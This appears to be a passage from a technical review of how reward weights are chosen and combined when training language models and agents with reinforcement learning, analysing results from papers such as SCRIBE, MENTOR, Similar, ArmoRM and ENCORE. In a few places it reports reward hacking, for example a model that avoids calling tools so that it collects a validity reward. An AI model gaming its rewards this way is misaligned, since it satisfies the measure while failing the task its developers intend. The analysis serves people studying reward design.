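Shu and colleagues conclude that equal weighting is the most robust, but their results support only the weaker claim that the choice of weights hardly mattered. Each unequal scheme leads on one benchmark, but none differs from equal weighting by more than 0.5 points on any benchmark, and the four schemes' averages lie within 0.14 points of one another. The equal-weight model scores 49.6 on MathVision in this comparison but 49.4 in the paper's main results, a discrepancy half as large as the apparent gain from emphasising logic.

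The form of the reward explains why these weights have little effect. The thinking reward is multiplied by two 0/1 rewards, one for a correct answer and one for a correct decision about whether the question needs reasoning. Under any weights, the product is zero if the answer is wrong and takes its full value if the response passes every check. The weights matter only for correct answers with partly flawed reasoning. If such a response fails only the logic check, for example, its thinking reward is 0.67 with equal weights and 0.5 with half the weight on logic. Replacing the product with an equally weighted sum of the three rewards lowered scores by 2.3 to 3.3 points, several times more than any change of weights within the product.

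*MedCaseAgent* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with six rewards for a model that plans medical case reports. Four weightings, including a uniform one, had averages between 70.65 and 71.68 on a scale of 0 to 100. The default weights, which count four rewards for content and evidence twice as much as two for formatting and images, scored highest, and the uniform weights scored 70.93. The weighting that favoured images did lead on image placement, with 74.6 against 74.0 for uniform weights. Setting the weight on retrieving the source article to zero lowered the average to 69.83, below all four of these weightings. The paper reports no repeated runs, and the 1.03-point spread among the four weightings is smaller than the range that *OpenThoughts-Agent* found among near-identical runs. *AirNav* (2026), which trains drones to follow instructions, tested a grid of nine weightings,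 and they changed the success rate by at most 1.5 points.

### Larger changes in weight

Some comparisons do show large effects. *Multi-GRPO* (2025) trains an image generator on three rewards: text rendering, colour, and PickScore, a model of human preferences. Raising the weight on PickScore from 1 to 4, 7 and 10 increased that reward and lowered the other two. This is expected when objectives conflict, and Liu and colleagues similarly traded accuracy against length by changing the length weight.

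*SCRIBE* (2026) trains a 4B model to use tools, with one reward for the process and one for the outcome. Equal weights performed much worse than unequal weights. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two mathematics tests and one tool-use test.

| Process weight : outcome weight | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 : 0.9 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| 0.3 : 0.7 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
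| 0.5 : 0.5 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| 0.7 : 0.3 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best results on all three tests, but the peak is oddly narrow. The settings on either side gave similar results to each other, and both were at least 15 points worse on tool use. The agreement among the tests is weaker evidence than agreement across separately trained models would be, because all three tests measure the same model and one unusually good training run would raise every score. Training several more models with these weights would show whether the peak is real.

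In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5B model on mathematics with a reward for correct answers and a second reward for individual steps. To score a step, they sampled continuations from that point and measured how much the step changed the chance of reaching the right answer. They gave the step reward a weight of 0.25, 0.5, 1 or 5 relative to the answer reward, and they repeated their runs.

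With 14 paired seeds, the three lower weights gave the same accuracy as no added reward, within a margin of 3 points. This margin is fairly wide, since training on the answer reward alone improved accuracy by only 5.6 points. A weight of 5 reduced accuracy by 12.4 points over eight seeds, with a 95% interval from 8.7 to 16.1.

The highest weight failed even though the added reward's updates stayed closely aligned, throughout training, with a separate estimate of the direction that would improve accuracy. The model's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with low weights, and its outputs became much more random. Singh and colleagues read this as a sign of over-optimisation. Their result makes it more credible that extra weight can destabilise training, as Rombach and colleagues suspect, though at a ratio of 5:1 in a different setting.

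### What a direct comparison can establish

Repeated runs can show that a change of weights caused a change in the result, though smaller effects require more runs. *OpenThoughts-Agent* reports a standard deviation between runs of 0.8 to 1.0 points. If the standard deviation is 1 point and the results are normally distributed, two single runs with the same weights will differ by more than a point almost half the time. A researcher would need eight runs for each weighting to bring twice the standard error of the difference down to 1 point. Singh and colleagues reduced the noise by giving every configuration the same prompts and evaluation samples under each seed, which let them compare runs in pairs.

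Training more models can't correct a measure that favours one weighting, so even a comparison of 20 *REMOR* models with each weighting would need blinded judgements by experts.

The result also depends on when training stops. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies cases in which a secondary reward gradually takes over from the main one, and finds that the weights affect when the takeover begins but not the final outcome. This is partly because GRPO's normalisation cancels the weight on the secondary reward in any group where no response earns the main one. A lower weight on the secondary reward may therefore seem to have prevented the takeover at step 500, but by step 2,000 it may be clear that it only delayed it.

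A comparison of nominal weights applies only to rewards whose spreads and correlations are similar to those in the experiment. Even if several replications found that equal weights work better for process diagrams, that would not show that 1:1 is the right ratio for other rewards.

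## Reward weights and the success rates of AI agents

Researchers can test reward weights more objectively on agents than on diagrams or peer reviews, because a program can often check whether an agent completed its task. For example, it can check whether a shopping agent put the right product in the cart. But a task may take dozens of steps, and a single reward at the end gives little indication of which steps were good. Developers therefore add rewards for intermediate behaviour, and have to decide how to weight these relative to one another and to success.

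### Five scores for each step

Miao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Virtual Agent Learning and Reasoning*, describe Similar, a reward model for agents that operate websites, phones and desktop computers. It gives every action five scores:

- Helpfulness is the share of the task that the step completes. It is negative if the step sets the agent back.
- Odds of success is the share of simulated continuations from that step that reach the right result.
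- Efficiency is the drop in the average number of steps still needed, divided by the number needed at the start.
- Task relevance is 1 if the step relates to the user's instruction and 0 if it doesn't.
- Coherence is 1 if the step follows sensibly from the previous one and 0 if it doesn't.

To create training data, Miao and colleagues had an agent continue from each step several times and computed the first three scores from the results. GPT-4o supplied the other two. In their example of a three-step task, the second step has a helpfulness of 1/3. Two of its three continuations succeed, so its odds of success are 2/3. It reduces the remaining steps from two to one, which gives an efficiency of 1/3, and it earns both yes-or-no points.

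At step i of a task with M steps, helpfulness has magnitude (1 − AC)/(M − i + 1), where AC is the progress credited so far. The printed formula has a minus sign for successful steps, but the example gives them +1/3, so the intended sign is evidently positive.

Miao and colleagues collected the steps with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible actions and runs more simulations on promising branches. They describe the value of a branch in the text as a weighted sum of the five scores, but their pseudocode adds the scores without weights.

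The unweighted sum gives the five scores unequal influence. In a ten-step task, a correct first step has a helpfulness of 0.1 and a wrong one −0.1, while an incoherent step loses a whole point. In the three-step example, relevance and coherence supply 2 of the 3.33 points. But the effect of these two scores on the search depends on how often they vary, and Miao and colleagues note that agents' actions are usually coherent.

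The finished reward model, Similar, combines the scores differently. It predicts all five scores from the screen and the proposed action, and a small gating network computes five non-negative weights from the prompt that add up to 1. The model can therefore put more weight on efficiency for one task and on relevance for another. The design resembles that of ArmoRM, an earlier reward model for chat responses.

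Miao and colleagues trained the gate on pairs of actions, adjusting only the gate so that the preferred action in each pair got the higher total. They had built the pairs from the dimension scores, so the gate could only learn priorities already implicit in those preferences. If the equal sum had decided which action was preferred, for instance, the best gate would assign nearly equal weights. Human annotators agreed with 79% to 94% of a sample of the preferences, depending on the dimension. That agreement supports the individual scores but is little evidence for how to weight them.

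### Success rates with Similar

Miao and colleagues tested Similar in training by using it to label actions collected with GPT-4o as preferred or rejected. They then trained two open agents, OS-Atlas and UGround, with Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without sampling new ones during training. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and Android World, a set of phone tasks.

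| Source of the preferences | OS-Atlas, WebArena | OS-Atlas, Android World | UGround, WebArena | UGround, Android World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 20.2 | 30.4 | 19.6 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision as judge | 22.4 | 31.3 | 23.4 | 33.0 |
| Simpler reward model | 27.0 | 33.6 | 29.6 | 33.8 |
| Full Similar | 37.3 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 34.6 |

Both trained reward models in the table started from Llama 3.2 Vision and used the same data. Replacing the simpler one with the full one raised OS-Atlas's success rate on WebArena by 10.3 points. Across this pair and a second pair based on Qwen2-VL, the gains ranged from 7.1 to 10.3 points on WebArena and from 0.8 to 2.1 points on Android World.

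The gate can't account for all of the improvement, because the two reward models were also trained differently. Miao and colleagues trained the simpler one with reinforcement learning, whereas the full one first learned to predict the five scores by regression. On held-out pairs of actions, the full model picked the more helpful action 60.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the simpler model. For efficiency, the figures were 61.2% and 46.1%. The gate only combines the scores, so it can't explain why each score became more accurate.

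The simpler model averaged only 50.6% accuracy on the held-out data, where guessing between two actions would be right half the time. It is hard to see how a judge this close to chance raised OS-Atlas's success rate on WebArena by almost seven points.

Miao and colleagues then removed dimensions to see which ones mattered. They did this without retraining the agent. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, and the reward model guided a search among them.

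| Dimensions used | WebArena | Android World |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 30.4 |
| Coherence | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Task relevance | 21.6 | 31.1 |
| Efficiency | 23.3 | 31.6 |
| Odds of success | 24.7 | 31.9 |
| Helpfulness | 26.1 | 32.5 |
| Helpfulness, odds of success and efficiency | 35.9 | 34.3 |
| All except helpfulness | 33.9 | 33.1 |
| All except coherence | 37.7 | 35.1 |
| All five | 38.2 | 35.4 |

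The three scores based on simulated outcomes account for 15.3 of the 17.6 points gained on WebArena. Helpfulness is the most useful single score, but removing it reduces the gain by only 4.3 points, probably because odds of success and efficiency come from the same simulations and contain some of the same information. Removing coherence reduces the gain by half a point.

Removing a dimension sets its weight to zero, which is a much larger change than the gate is likely to make. The correlations between the five scores are all below 0.47. If the scores had equal spread and every pair had a correlation of 0.3, a sum that tripled one weight would have a correlation of 0.95 with the equal average, or 0.87 if the scores were uncorrelated. A gate that made moderate adjustments would therefore usually choose the same action as equal weights.

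The results support scoring steps on several dimensions, but they leave open whether unequal weights improve on equal ones. A version of Similar with all five weights fixed at 0.2 would test this directly without a new reward model, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a version.

### Five more comparisons

Other work on agents and tool use varies the weights or the mix of rewards more directly. *MENTOR* (Choi, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains small models to use tools with guidance from a larger teacher. *SCRIBE* combines a reward for intermediate steps with one for the final outcome. *CAREAgent* (Hou, Huai and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent to write clinical orders such as prescriptions and tests. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to use tools safely, and *WebUIProof* (Tsai, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write working web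 pages.

| Work | Task and measure | Weights or rewards compared | Results | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Tool use: accuracy on mathematics, function calling and retrieval questions | Correctness, alignment and validity at 7:3:1 or 1:1:1 | 27.95, 31.52, 21.08 or 27.06, 30.74, 20.41 | One training run, three evaluations |
| *SCRIBE* | Tool use: accuracy on MATH500, AIME 2025 and function calling | Process and outcome at 3:7 or 1:1 | 95.8, 63.3, 51.3 or 91.0, 51.7, 36.1 | Eight runs, not stated to be separate trainings |
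| Hou and colleagues | Clinical orders: F1 on three tests | Format, reasoning and answer at 1:3:6 or 1:1:1 | 31.75, 23.75, 31.86 or 30.36, 22.74, 27.86 | Three runs of unstated kind |
| Loye and colleagues | Safe tool use: safety and utility | Fixed weights or weights written by a judge model | Fixed weights differ by +0.1 to +3.0 on safety and −1.0 to +0.8 on utility | One result for each of three models |
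| Tsai and colleagues | Web pages: accuracy on interaction tests | Combined reward or screenshot score alone | 41.8 or 38.8; 33.4 or 27.1 | One result for each of two models |

Only the first three rows include a true equal-weight setting, and in all three the unequal default did better on every measure, by margins ranging from less than one point to more than 15. Working out how each change of weights affects the ranking of responses helps in judging which of these margins to believe.

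### Right answers and sound reasoning

Hou and colleagues give each response a score of 1 or −1 for format, for reasoning and for the answer. A language model judges the reasoning and the answer. Because the scores are so coarse, the weights matter mostly when they determine which of two imperfect responses ranks higher. The table shows total rewards for two well-formatted responses, with the weights scaled to add up to 1.

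| Response | 1:1:1 | 1:3:6 | 1:6:3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, flawed reasoning | 0.33 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Wrong answer, sound reasoning | 0.33 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Equal weights give these responses the same score. Weights of 1:3:6 give a higher score to the response with the right answer, and weights of 1:6:3 to the one with sound reasoning. Under 1:3:6, the answer has more than half the total weight, so a response with the right answer scores higher than any response with a wrong one, whatever their format and reasoning.

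The measure of success is an F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's proposed orders that are right with the share of reference orders that it found. The answer reward matches this score most closely, so favouring right answers should help, and the results are consistent with this. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model scored 29.99, 23.24 and 28.29 on the three tests. Reinforcement learning with equal weights barely changed these scores (+0.37, −0.50 and −0.43). With weights of 1:3:6, the changes were +1.76, +0.51 and +3.57. With weights of 1:6:3, the model scored slightly lower than before reinforcement learning on all three tests.

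Hou and colleagues explain that supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model the format and basic reasoning, so the answer was the main thing left to improve. They also suggest that too much weight on reasoning encourages arguments that look coherent but lead to worse orders. The explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it separately.

The largest difference, 4.0 points between 1:3:6 and equal weights, is on ClinicalBench, which was not used in training. The other two differences, 1.0 and 1.4 points, are less certain. When Hou and colleagues started from a model fine-tuned on a different mix of data, reinforcement learning with their reward changed the scores by −0.56, −1.96 and +1.61. The effect of reinforcement learning can evidently vary by a few points for reasons other than the weights.

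### Eight settings for tool use

Choi and colleagues tested more settings and found smaller effects. Their correctness reward is 1 if the final answer matches the teacher's, and they kept only problems that the teacher had solved. The alignment reward is 1 if the model uses the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order. The validity reward is 1 if every tool call runs without an error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics, the Berkeley function-calling benchmark and questions that require retrieving documents. The weights in the table are for correctness, alignment and validity.

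| Weights | Mathematics | Function calling | Retrieval | Ranks responses as the default does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 (default) | 27.95 | 31.52 | 21.08 | Yes |
| 1.0, 0.3, 0.1 | 27.69 | 30.94 | 19.92 | Yes |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 26.84 | 30.75 | 20.22 | Yes |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 27.31 | 31.02 | 20.54 | Yes |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 27.32 | 30.51 | 20.04 | No |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 26.97 | 30.18 | 18.62 | No |
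| 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 27.51 | 31.08 | 20.86 | No |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 27.06 | 30.74 | 20.41 | No |

The default setting scored highest on all three tasks, and Choi and colleagues interpret the table as a set of trade-offs around a balanced optimum. The last column is a reason to read the results more cautiously. Three 0/1 rewards allow only eight kinds of response, and the first four settings all rank these by correctness, then alignment, then validity. These settings differ only in the relative sizes of the advantages, yet their scores differ by up to 1.11 points on mathematics, 0.77 on function calling and 1.16 on retrieval. Equal weights score below the default by similar amounts (0.89, 0.78 and 0.67 points).

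Equal weights can give a wrong answer the same reward as a correct one. One response might solve a problem without tools and earn the points for correctness and validity but not alignment. Another might use the teacher's tools without errors and still get the wrong answer. Equal weights give both responses 0.67, while the default gives the first 0.8 and the second 0.4. If such pairs were common, equal weights would greatly weaken the incentive to answer correctly. The small loss in accuracy suggests that they were rare or that the other rewards usually agreed with the correctness reward.

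These figures are uncertain. In the same paper's main results, which average ten evaluations instead of three, the default weights score 33.52 on function calling, 2.0 points higher than in the table. That gap is larger than the difference between any two of the eight settings in the table, which is at most 1.34 points.

Leaving out rewards had larger effects. Training on correctness alone gave 25.94 on mathematics and 18.22 on retrieval. Without the correctness reward, the scores fell to 24.63 and 14.02. The model's tool choices also became less like the teacher's, even though the alignment reward was one of only two left.

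Combining the correctness and validity rewards without the alignment reward gave the strangest result, a retrieval accuracy of only 8.61, which was less than half the score for correctness alone. This may be because a model that never calls a tool makes no invalid calls and so receives the full validity reward. The training curves fit this explanation, since the model drifted towards avoiding tools whenever Choi and colleagues left out the alignment reward. A reward that looks like a harmless safeguard may therefore need another reward alongside it, and no choice of positive weights for correctness and validity would supply the incentive that the alignment reward provides.

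### The peak at 0.3

The narrow peak in the *SCRIBE* results is harder to explain. On function calling, the model trained with a process weight of 0.1 instead of 0.3 scored barely above the untrained model's 33.0%.

In *SCRIBE*, a judge scores each intermediate step against a checklist for the skill involved, and the process reward averages these scores. Suppose the process and outcome rewards both run from 0 to 1. If the outcome has more than half the weight, every successful response ranks above every failed one, and the process reward only orders responses with the same outcome. Process weights of 0.1 and 0.3 therefore produce the same ranking in every group. If all the responses in a group succeed or all fail, GRPO's normalisation also cancels the process weight, so both weights give the same advantages.

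The two settings differ only in groups that contain both successes and failures. For such a group, the table shows how much of the variation in the total reward comes from the process reward, assuming that half the responses succeed, the process scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two rewards are uncorrelated.

| Process weight | Effective weight of the process reward | Function calling |
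|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2% | 33.3 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 51.3 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 36.1 |
| 0.7 | 47% | 29.9 |

The effective weight rises smoothly, so this calculation does not predict a sudden peak at 0.3. If the process reward kept the judge's original scale of 0 to 3, its effective weights would be larger but would still rise smoothly. The calculation better explains the poor result at 0.7, where the process reward is nearly as influential as the outcome and a failed response can outrank a successful one. Accuracy on MATH500 fell to 82.7% at that setting, below the untrained model's 89.1%.

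Unsuccessful training runs at process weights of 0.1 and 0.5 would explain the peak better than the weights themselves. A simpler baseline that scored individual steps with the same judge, but without the skill checklists, reached 44.6% on function calling. It would be odd if adding the checklists and shifting some weight to the outcome made the model 11 points worse. The researchers also developed their method with a process weight of 0.3 and kept all other settings fixed during the comparison. A learning rate or training length that suits 0.3 might work less well at 0.1 or 0.5, although the calculation gives little reason to expect a large difference between 0.1 and 0.3.

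### Agents with more than one measure of success

*RUBAS* rewards an agent for safe choice of tools, safe inputs to the tools, a safe final response, and helpfulness. Success includes helpfulness because an agent that refused every request would be safe but useless. Each score is based on a set of yes-or-no criteria, and the total reward is a weighted average of the four scores. Loye and colleagues compared fixed weights with weights that a judge model wrote for each task along with the criteria.

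The fixed weights did better on safety for all three models, but by only 0.1 to 3.0 points. On utility, measured by function-calling accuracy, the difference ranged from −1.0 to +0.8. Loye and colleagues chose the fixed weights because they are simpler and easier to reproduce. These weights can differ between harmful, sensitive and benign requests, so the experiment compares two ways of setting weights and doesn't test equal weighting.

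Removing a reward entirely had a larger effect. The full reward gave a safety score of 84.1 and a utility score of 79.5. Without the reward for a safe final response, safety fell to 72.1 and utility hardly changed. Without the reward for safe tool inputs, safety rose to 90.3 but utility fell to 75.7. Without the helpfulness reward, utility fell to 77.4 and safety improved slightly. The last two changes trade utility for safety, so whether they are improvements depends on how much the developer values each.

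The baselines in the same paper show the danger of considering safety alone. After preference training, GLM-4.7-Flash had an average risk score of 6.9%, compared with 28.2% for the model trained with the full reward. But its function-calling accuracy was zero, and it avoided harm because it no longer worked as an agent.

Tsai and colleagues compare training on a combined reward with training on just one of its components. In their benchmark, another agent clicks, types and scrolls through a generated web page to test whether it works. The combined reward adds together a score for the page's appearance, the share of interaction tests it passes, and a penalty for common coding faults. Before reinforcement learning, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B model had an accuracy of 26.1%, counting each partly completed test as half. Training on the appearance score alone raised this to 38.8%, and training on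 the combined reward raised it to 41.8%. For the smaller MiMo-7B, the three figures were 23.8%, 27.1% and 33.4%.

Most of the gain for the larger model therefore came from the appearance reward, which didn't depend on whether the buttons worked. A page has to load before it can look good, so training on appearance also helped the model learn to write code that builds. The share of pages that failed to build fell from 56% to 41% with the appearance reward alone, and to 36% with the combined reward. Tsai and colleagues found that training only on interaction tests tends to produce minimal pages that work but look bare. Accuracy counts only interactions, so it doesn't measure the full benefit of rewarding appearance.

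### When extra weight on success helps

In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and *SCRIBE*, one reward closely matches the measure of success. The best setting in each gave that reward more than half of the total weight (60%, 64% and 70%). If all the rewards have the same range, a weight above half ensures that no combination of the other rewards can make a failed response outrank a successful one. Equal weighting gives each reward exactly half of the total when there are two rewards, and less when there are three or more.

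More weight on success helped only up to a point. When Choi and colleagues varied only the correctness weight, the model did better on all three tasks when that weight was 64% of the total than when it was 56% or 71%. In *SCRIBE*, a 90% weight on the outcome did about as well as equal weights. Hou and colleagues didn't test an answer weight above 60%.

The other rewards remain useful because success is often too rare to learn from. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time and the algorithm samples four responses, all four fail in 41% of groups (0.8⁴). In those groups, only the other rewards can distinguish the failures that came closer to success. GRPO's normalisation cancels their weight relative to success there, so a small positive weight can have much of the effect of a large one, while a weight of zero removes the signal. This helps explain why leaving out a reward had larger effects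 in *MENTOR* than changing its weight.

The same mechanism can do harm if the additional rewards are misleading. When every response in a group fails, giving polished reasoning a low nominal weight does little to limit its influence, because polish may be the only thing that distinguishes the responses, and training then favours the most polished failure. Choi and colleagues' validity reward may have had this effect, since avoiding tools was the easiest way to earn it.

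Extra weight on the success reward can also hurt if that reward is inaccurate or leaves out something developers care about. A model trained only to pass interaction tests may produce web pages that people don't want to use. The clinical agent's answer reward and its F1 score both rely on language models as judges. If these judges share a bias, more weight on the answer reward could raise the F1 score partly because the agent learns to exploit that bias.

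Combining signals can help even when there is only one objective. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, one experiment mixed two credit signals, which estimate how much each step contributed to success. An equal mix scored 93.05%, compared with about 85% for either signal alone, and an adaptive mix scored 96.88%. Both signals estimate the same thing, so averaging them may reduce the error. The result is little help in deciding how to weight objectives that conflict, such as safety and helpfulness.

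Changing the weights is only one way to change the balance between rewards. GDPO, which normalises each reward separately, raised tool-calling accuracy by 1.7 and 2.6 points without changing the nominal weights. Both gains are larger than the gap between default and equal weights on any task in the *MENTOR* comparison.

### The advantage of a tuned default

All three experiments that test equal weights compare them with a default that the researchers had chosen for their own method. In each experiment, the default did best on every task measure, among eight settings in *MENTOR*, four in *SCRIBE* and three in *CAREAgent*. If the weights made no difference and the defaults were picked at random, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 96 (1/8 × 1/4 × 1/3). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the results. The defaults may really be better, or the researchers may have chosen them because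 they had done well in noisy experiments.

Choosing the best of several settings can produce a sizeable lead from noise alone. If eight settings are equally good and single-run results have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of the eight will beat the average of the other seven by about 0.8 points. In the *MENTOR* comparison, the default beat the average of the others by 0.7 points on mathematics, 0.8 on function calling and 1.0 on retrieval.

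How much of the lead comes from selection depends on whether the researchers picked the default before or after seeing the results they published. Choi and colleagues report that they watched the individual rewards during training, adjusted the weights when one reward dominated or training became unstable, and chose the final setting using a development set. This is a sensible way to build a working system, and using a separate development set reduces selection bias. They acknowledge that a full search would have taken too much computation, since every setting requires its own training run.

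Researchers usually choose the learning rate, the number of training steps and the wording of the judge's instructions while using their default weights. If they then switch to equal weights and change nothing else, they test equal weights with settings chosen for the default ones. This isolates the effect of the weights, but it doesn't show how well equal weights could perform if the researchers tuned the other settings for them.

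Hou and colleagues compared 1:3:6 only with equal weights and with 1:6:3, which puts the most weight on reasoning. Their results are good evidence that 1:3:6 works better than those two settings on their task, but 1:1:8 or a reward for the answer alone might work better still.

A fairer test would give equal and unequal weights the same tuning budget, select the best version of each on development tasks, and then retrain both with new seeds. None of the three experiments does this. The ClinicalBench result is still the most convincing case for unequal weights, because the difference is large, the test is separate from the training data, and the way the weights rank right and wrong answers explains why the difference should occur.

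## Weights learned from preferences or written into rubrics

Tuning weights by hand takes a separate training run for every setting, so researchers can try only a few. Fitting the weights to data takes far less compute, because developers don't need to train a policy until they have chosen the weights. They take pairs of responses that people have already compared, score each response on every objective, and search for weights that give the preferred responses higher totals.

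### Fitting weights to preference pairs

The standard tool is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which also underlies the formula σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) for fitting reward models. Let d_k be the preferred response's lead on reward k, which is negative if it trails. The weights give the observed choice a probability of σ(Σ w_k d_k), and the Bradley-Terry loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

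L = −log σ(w_1 d_1 + … + w_K d_K)

Gradient descent changes weight k in proportion to d_k × (1 − σ(Σ w_k d_k)), where d_k is the preferred response's score on reward k minus the other response's score. A weight rises when the preferred response scores higher on that reward, and the change is largest when the current weights gave the choice a low probability. Suppose safety and helpfulness both start with a weight of 1, and people prefer a response that leads by 0.6 on safety but trails by 0.4 on helpfulness. The weights give this choice a probability of σ(0.2) = 0.55. With a step size of 1, the update raises the safety weight to 1.27 and lowers the helpfulness weight to 0.82.

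Fitted weights reflect how well a score predicts people's choices, not how much people care about the quality being scored. If people care equally about two qualities but a judge scores one of them erratically, that score predicts their choices less well and gets a smaller weight. Fitting can also produce implausible weights. For example, Taechoyotin and Acuna's first preference model for peer reviews gave criticism a negative weight.

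### ArmoRM and its gate

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) let the weights vary with the prompt. To build their reward model, ArmoRM, they froze an existing Llama-3 8B preference model and added 19 regression heads, linear outputs that each predict one rating, such as helpfulness, correctness or verbosity. They fitted these heads to ratings from eight datasets. Ratings contain information that preference labels omit, since a pair of responses rated 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3.

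A small gating network then takes the prompt as input and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Wang and colleagues argue that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily on prompts that invite unsafe answers and very little on mathematics homework. The network's input doesn't include the response, so all responses to a prompt get the same weights, and a policy can't change them by rewording its answer.

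With the heads frozen, Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten sets of preference pairs. If R_w and R_l are the weighted totals of the preferred and the rejected response, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(βR_w) / (exp(βR_w) + exp(βR_l)) ] = −log σ(β(R_w − R_l))

The scaling factor β is necessary because the weights add up to 1 and the two responses' totals may differ very little. It starts at 100 and changes during training. If the totals differ by 0.02, the preferred response gets a probability of 50.5% with a β of 1 and 88% with a β of 100.

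Most of the 19 scores rise with the length of the response, so any set of non-negative weights would favour long answers. Wang and colleagues override this tendency in the data instead of learning it. They subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This gives verbosity a negative weight in the total, although the gate can produce only non-negative weights.

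ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses first. The preference model that supplied its frozen network scored 83.6. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4). ArmoRM also had new training data, separate scores and the correction for length, so this comparison can't isolate the gate's contribution. Comparing ArmoRM with a version that weighted the same 19 scores equally would have isolated it.

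### Entropy as a discount

In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. A 70B Llama model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on every rule, and an 8B model learned to predict the ratings. Rules with more scattered ratings were less accurate at picking the response that people preferred. Li and colleagues measured the scatter by entropy, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of responses that received each rating. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

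ENCORE turns this pattern into weights without any training:

w_k = exp(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(−H_j/τ)

The default τ is 2. Suppose ratings run from 1 to 5 and the logarithms are natural. A rule whose ratings are spread evenly over the five levels has an entropy of 1.61. A rule with 90% of its ratings at the top level and the rest spread evenly over the other four has an entropy of 0.46, so it gets 1.8 times as much weight. On a five-point scale, the ratio between two weights can't exceed √5, or about 2.2, so ENCORE departs only moderately from equal weighting. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety tests for two versions of the 8B model.

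| Weights on the ten rules | Llama 3.1 version | Llama 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 88.5 | 83.1 |
| Gating network, as in ArmoRM | 86.0 | not tested |
| Equal | 85.5 | 77.7 |
| Random, average of three draws | 84.2 | 80.6 |
| One rule at random, average of three draws | 76.4 | 78.1 |

The learned gate beat equal weights by only half a point. Most of ENCORE's 3.0-point lead in the first column comes from one of the five tests, a set of questions a model should decline to answer (91.9 against 79.4). Nearly all the rest comes from harmless questions that sound dangerous (72.4 against 70.4). In the second column, equal weights did worse than random ones, mainly because they scored only 42.0 on those harmless questions, compared with 68.8 for ENCORE.

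Li and colleagues support their formula with a theorem about the Bradley-Terry loss. If a rule rates preferred and rejected responses equally on average, its lead d_k averages zero and gradient descent hardly moves its weight, so a weight that starts near zero stays there. This is correct, but the theorem equates such a rule with one of maximal entropy, and neither property implies the other. A rule could spread its ratings evenly over five levels and still rank every pair correctly, while a rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and cannot rank any pair. The support for using entropy therefore comes from the observed correlations, each of which covers only ten rules.

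Part of the gain may also have a simpler explanation. Rules with scattered ratings usually have a large standard deviation (σ), so they have large effective weights when the nominal weights are equal. Lowering their nominal weights evens out the rules' influence, much as setting each weight to 1/σ would. A comparison with 1/σ weights would show whether entropy weighting adds anything.

### Better scores with equal weights

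Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, improved the scores instead of the weights. Preference pairs are plentiful, but good ratings of separate qualities are scarce, so models that predict such ratings are often weak. Their model, SMORM, has one shared network with two outputs, a single preference score s and a set of attribute scores a_1 to a_K. It learns both at once by minimising the sum of two average losses:

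L = −log σ(s(y_w) − s(y_l)) + Σ_k (a_k − rating_k)²

The first term uses preference pairs and the second uses rated responses, which can come from different datasets. Zhang and colleagues average the attribute scores with equal weights. They trained Mistral-7B on 40,000 preference pairs and 20,000 human-rated responses, and the average of its attribute scores reached 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 66.0 for a model trained on the ratings alone. Training on both kinds of data also improved the preference score, which rose from 64.2 to 71.0 with the smaller Gemma 2B and the same data.

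The gain of 13.9 points is much larger than ENCORE's gains of 3.0 and 5.4 over equal weights, although the tests cover different material. When the component scores are poor, improving them may help more than any choice of weights. Zhang and colleagues also trained a preference model and an attribute model separately, averaged their scores with equal weights, and used the average to pick the best of many sampled responses. The average did worse than the preference model alone because the weaker attribute model lowered its quality.

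They also trained policies with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and scored the results with a separate, larger reward model. When an ordinary preference model supplied the training reward, that reward kept rising, but the larger model's score rose at first and then fell. With SMORM, both kept rising. However, the larger model might make some of the same errors as SMORM, since it is also a reward model.

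### Accuracy on stored pairs and the trained policy

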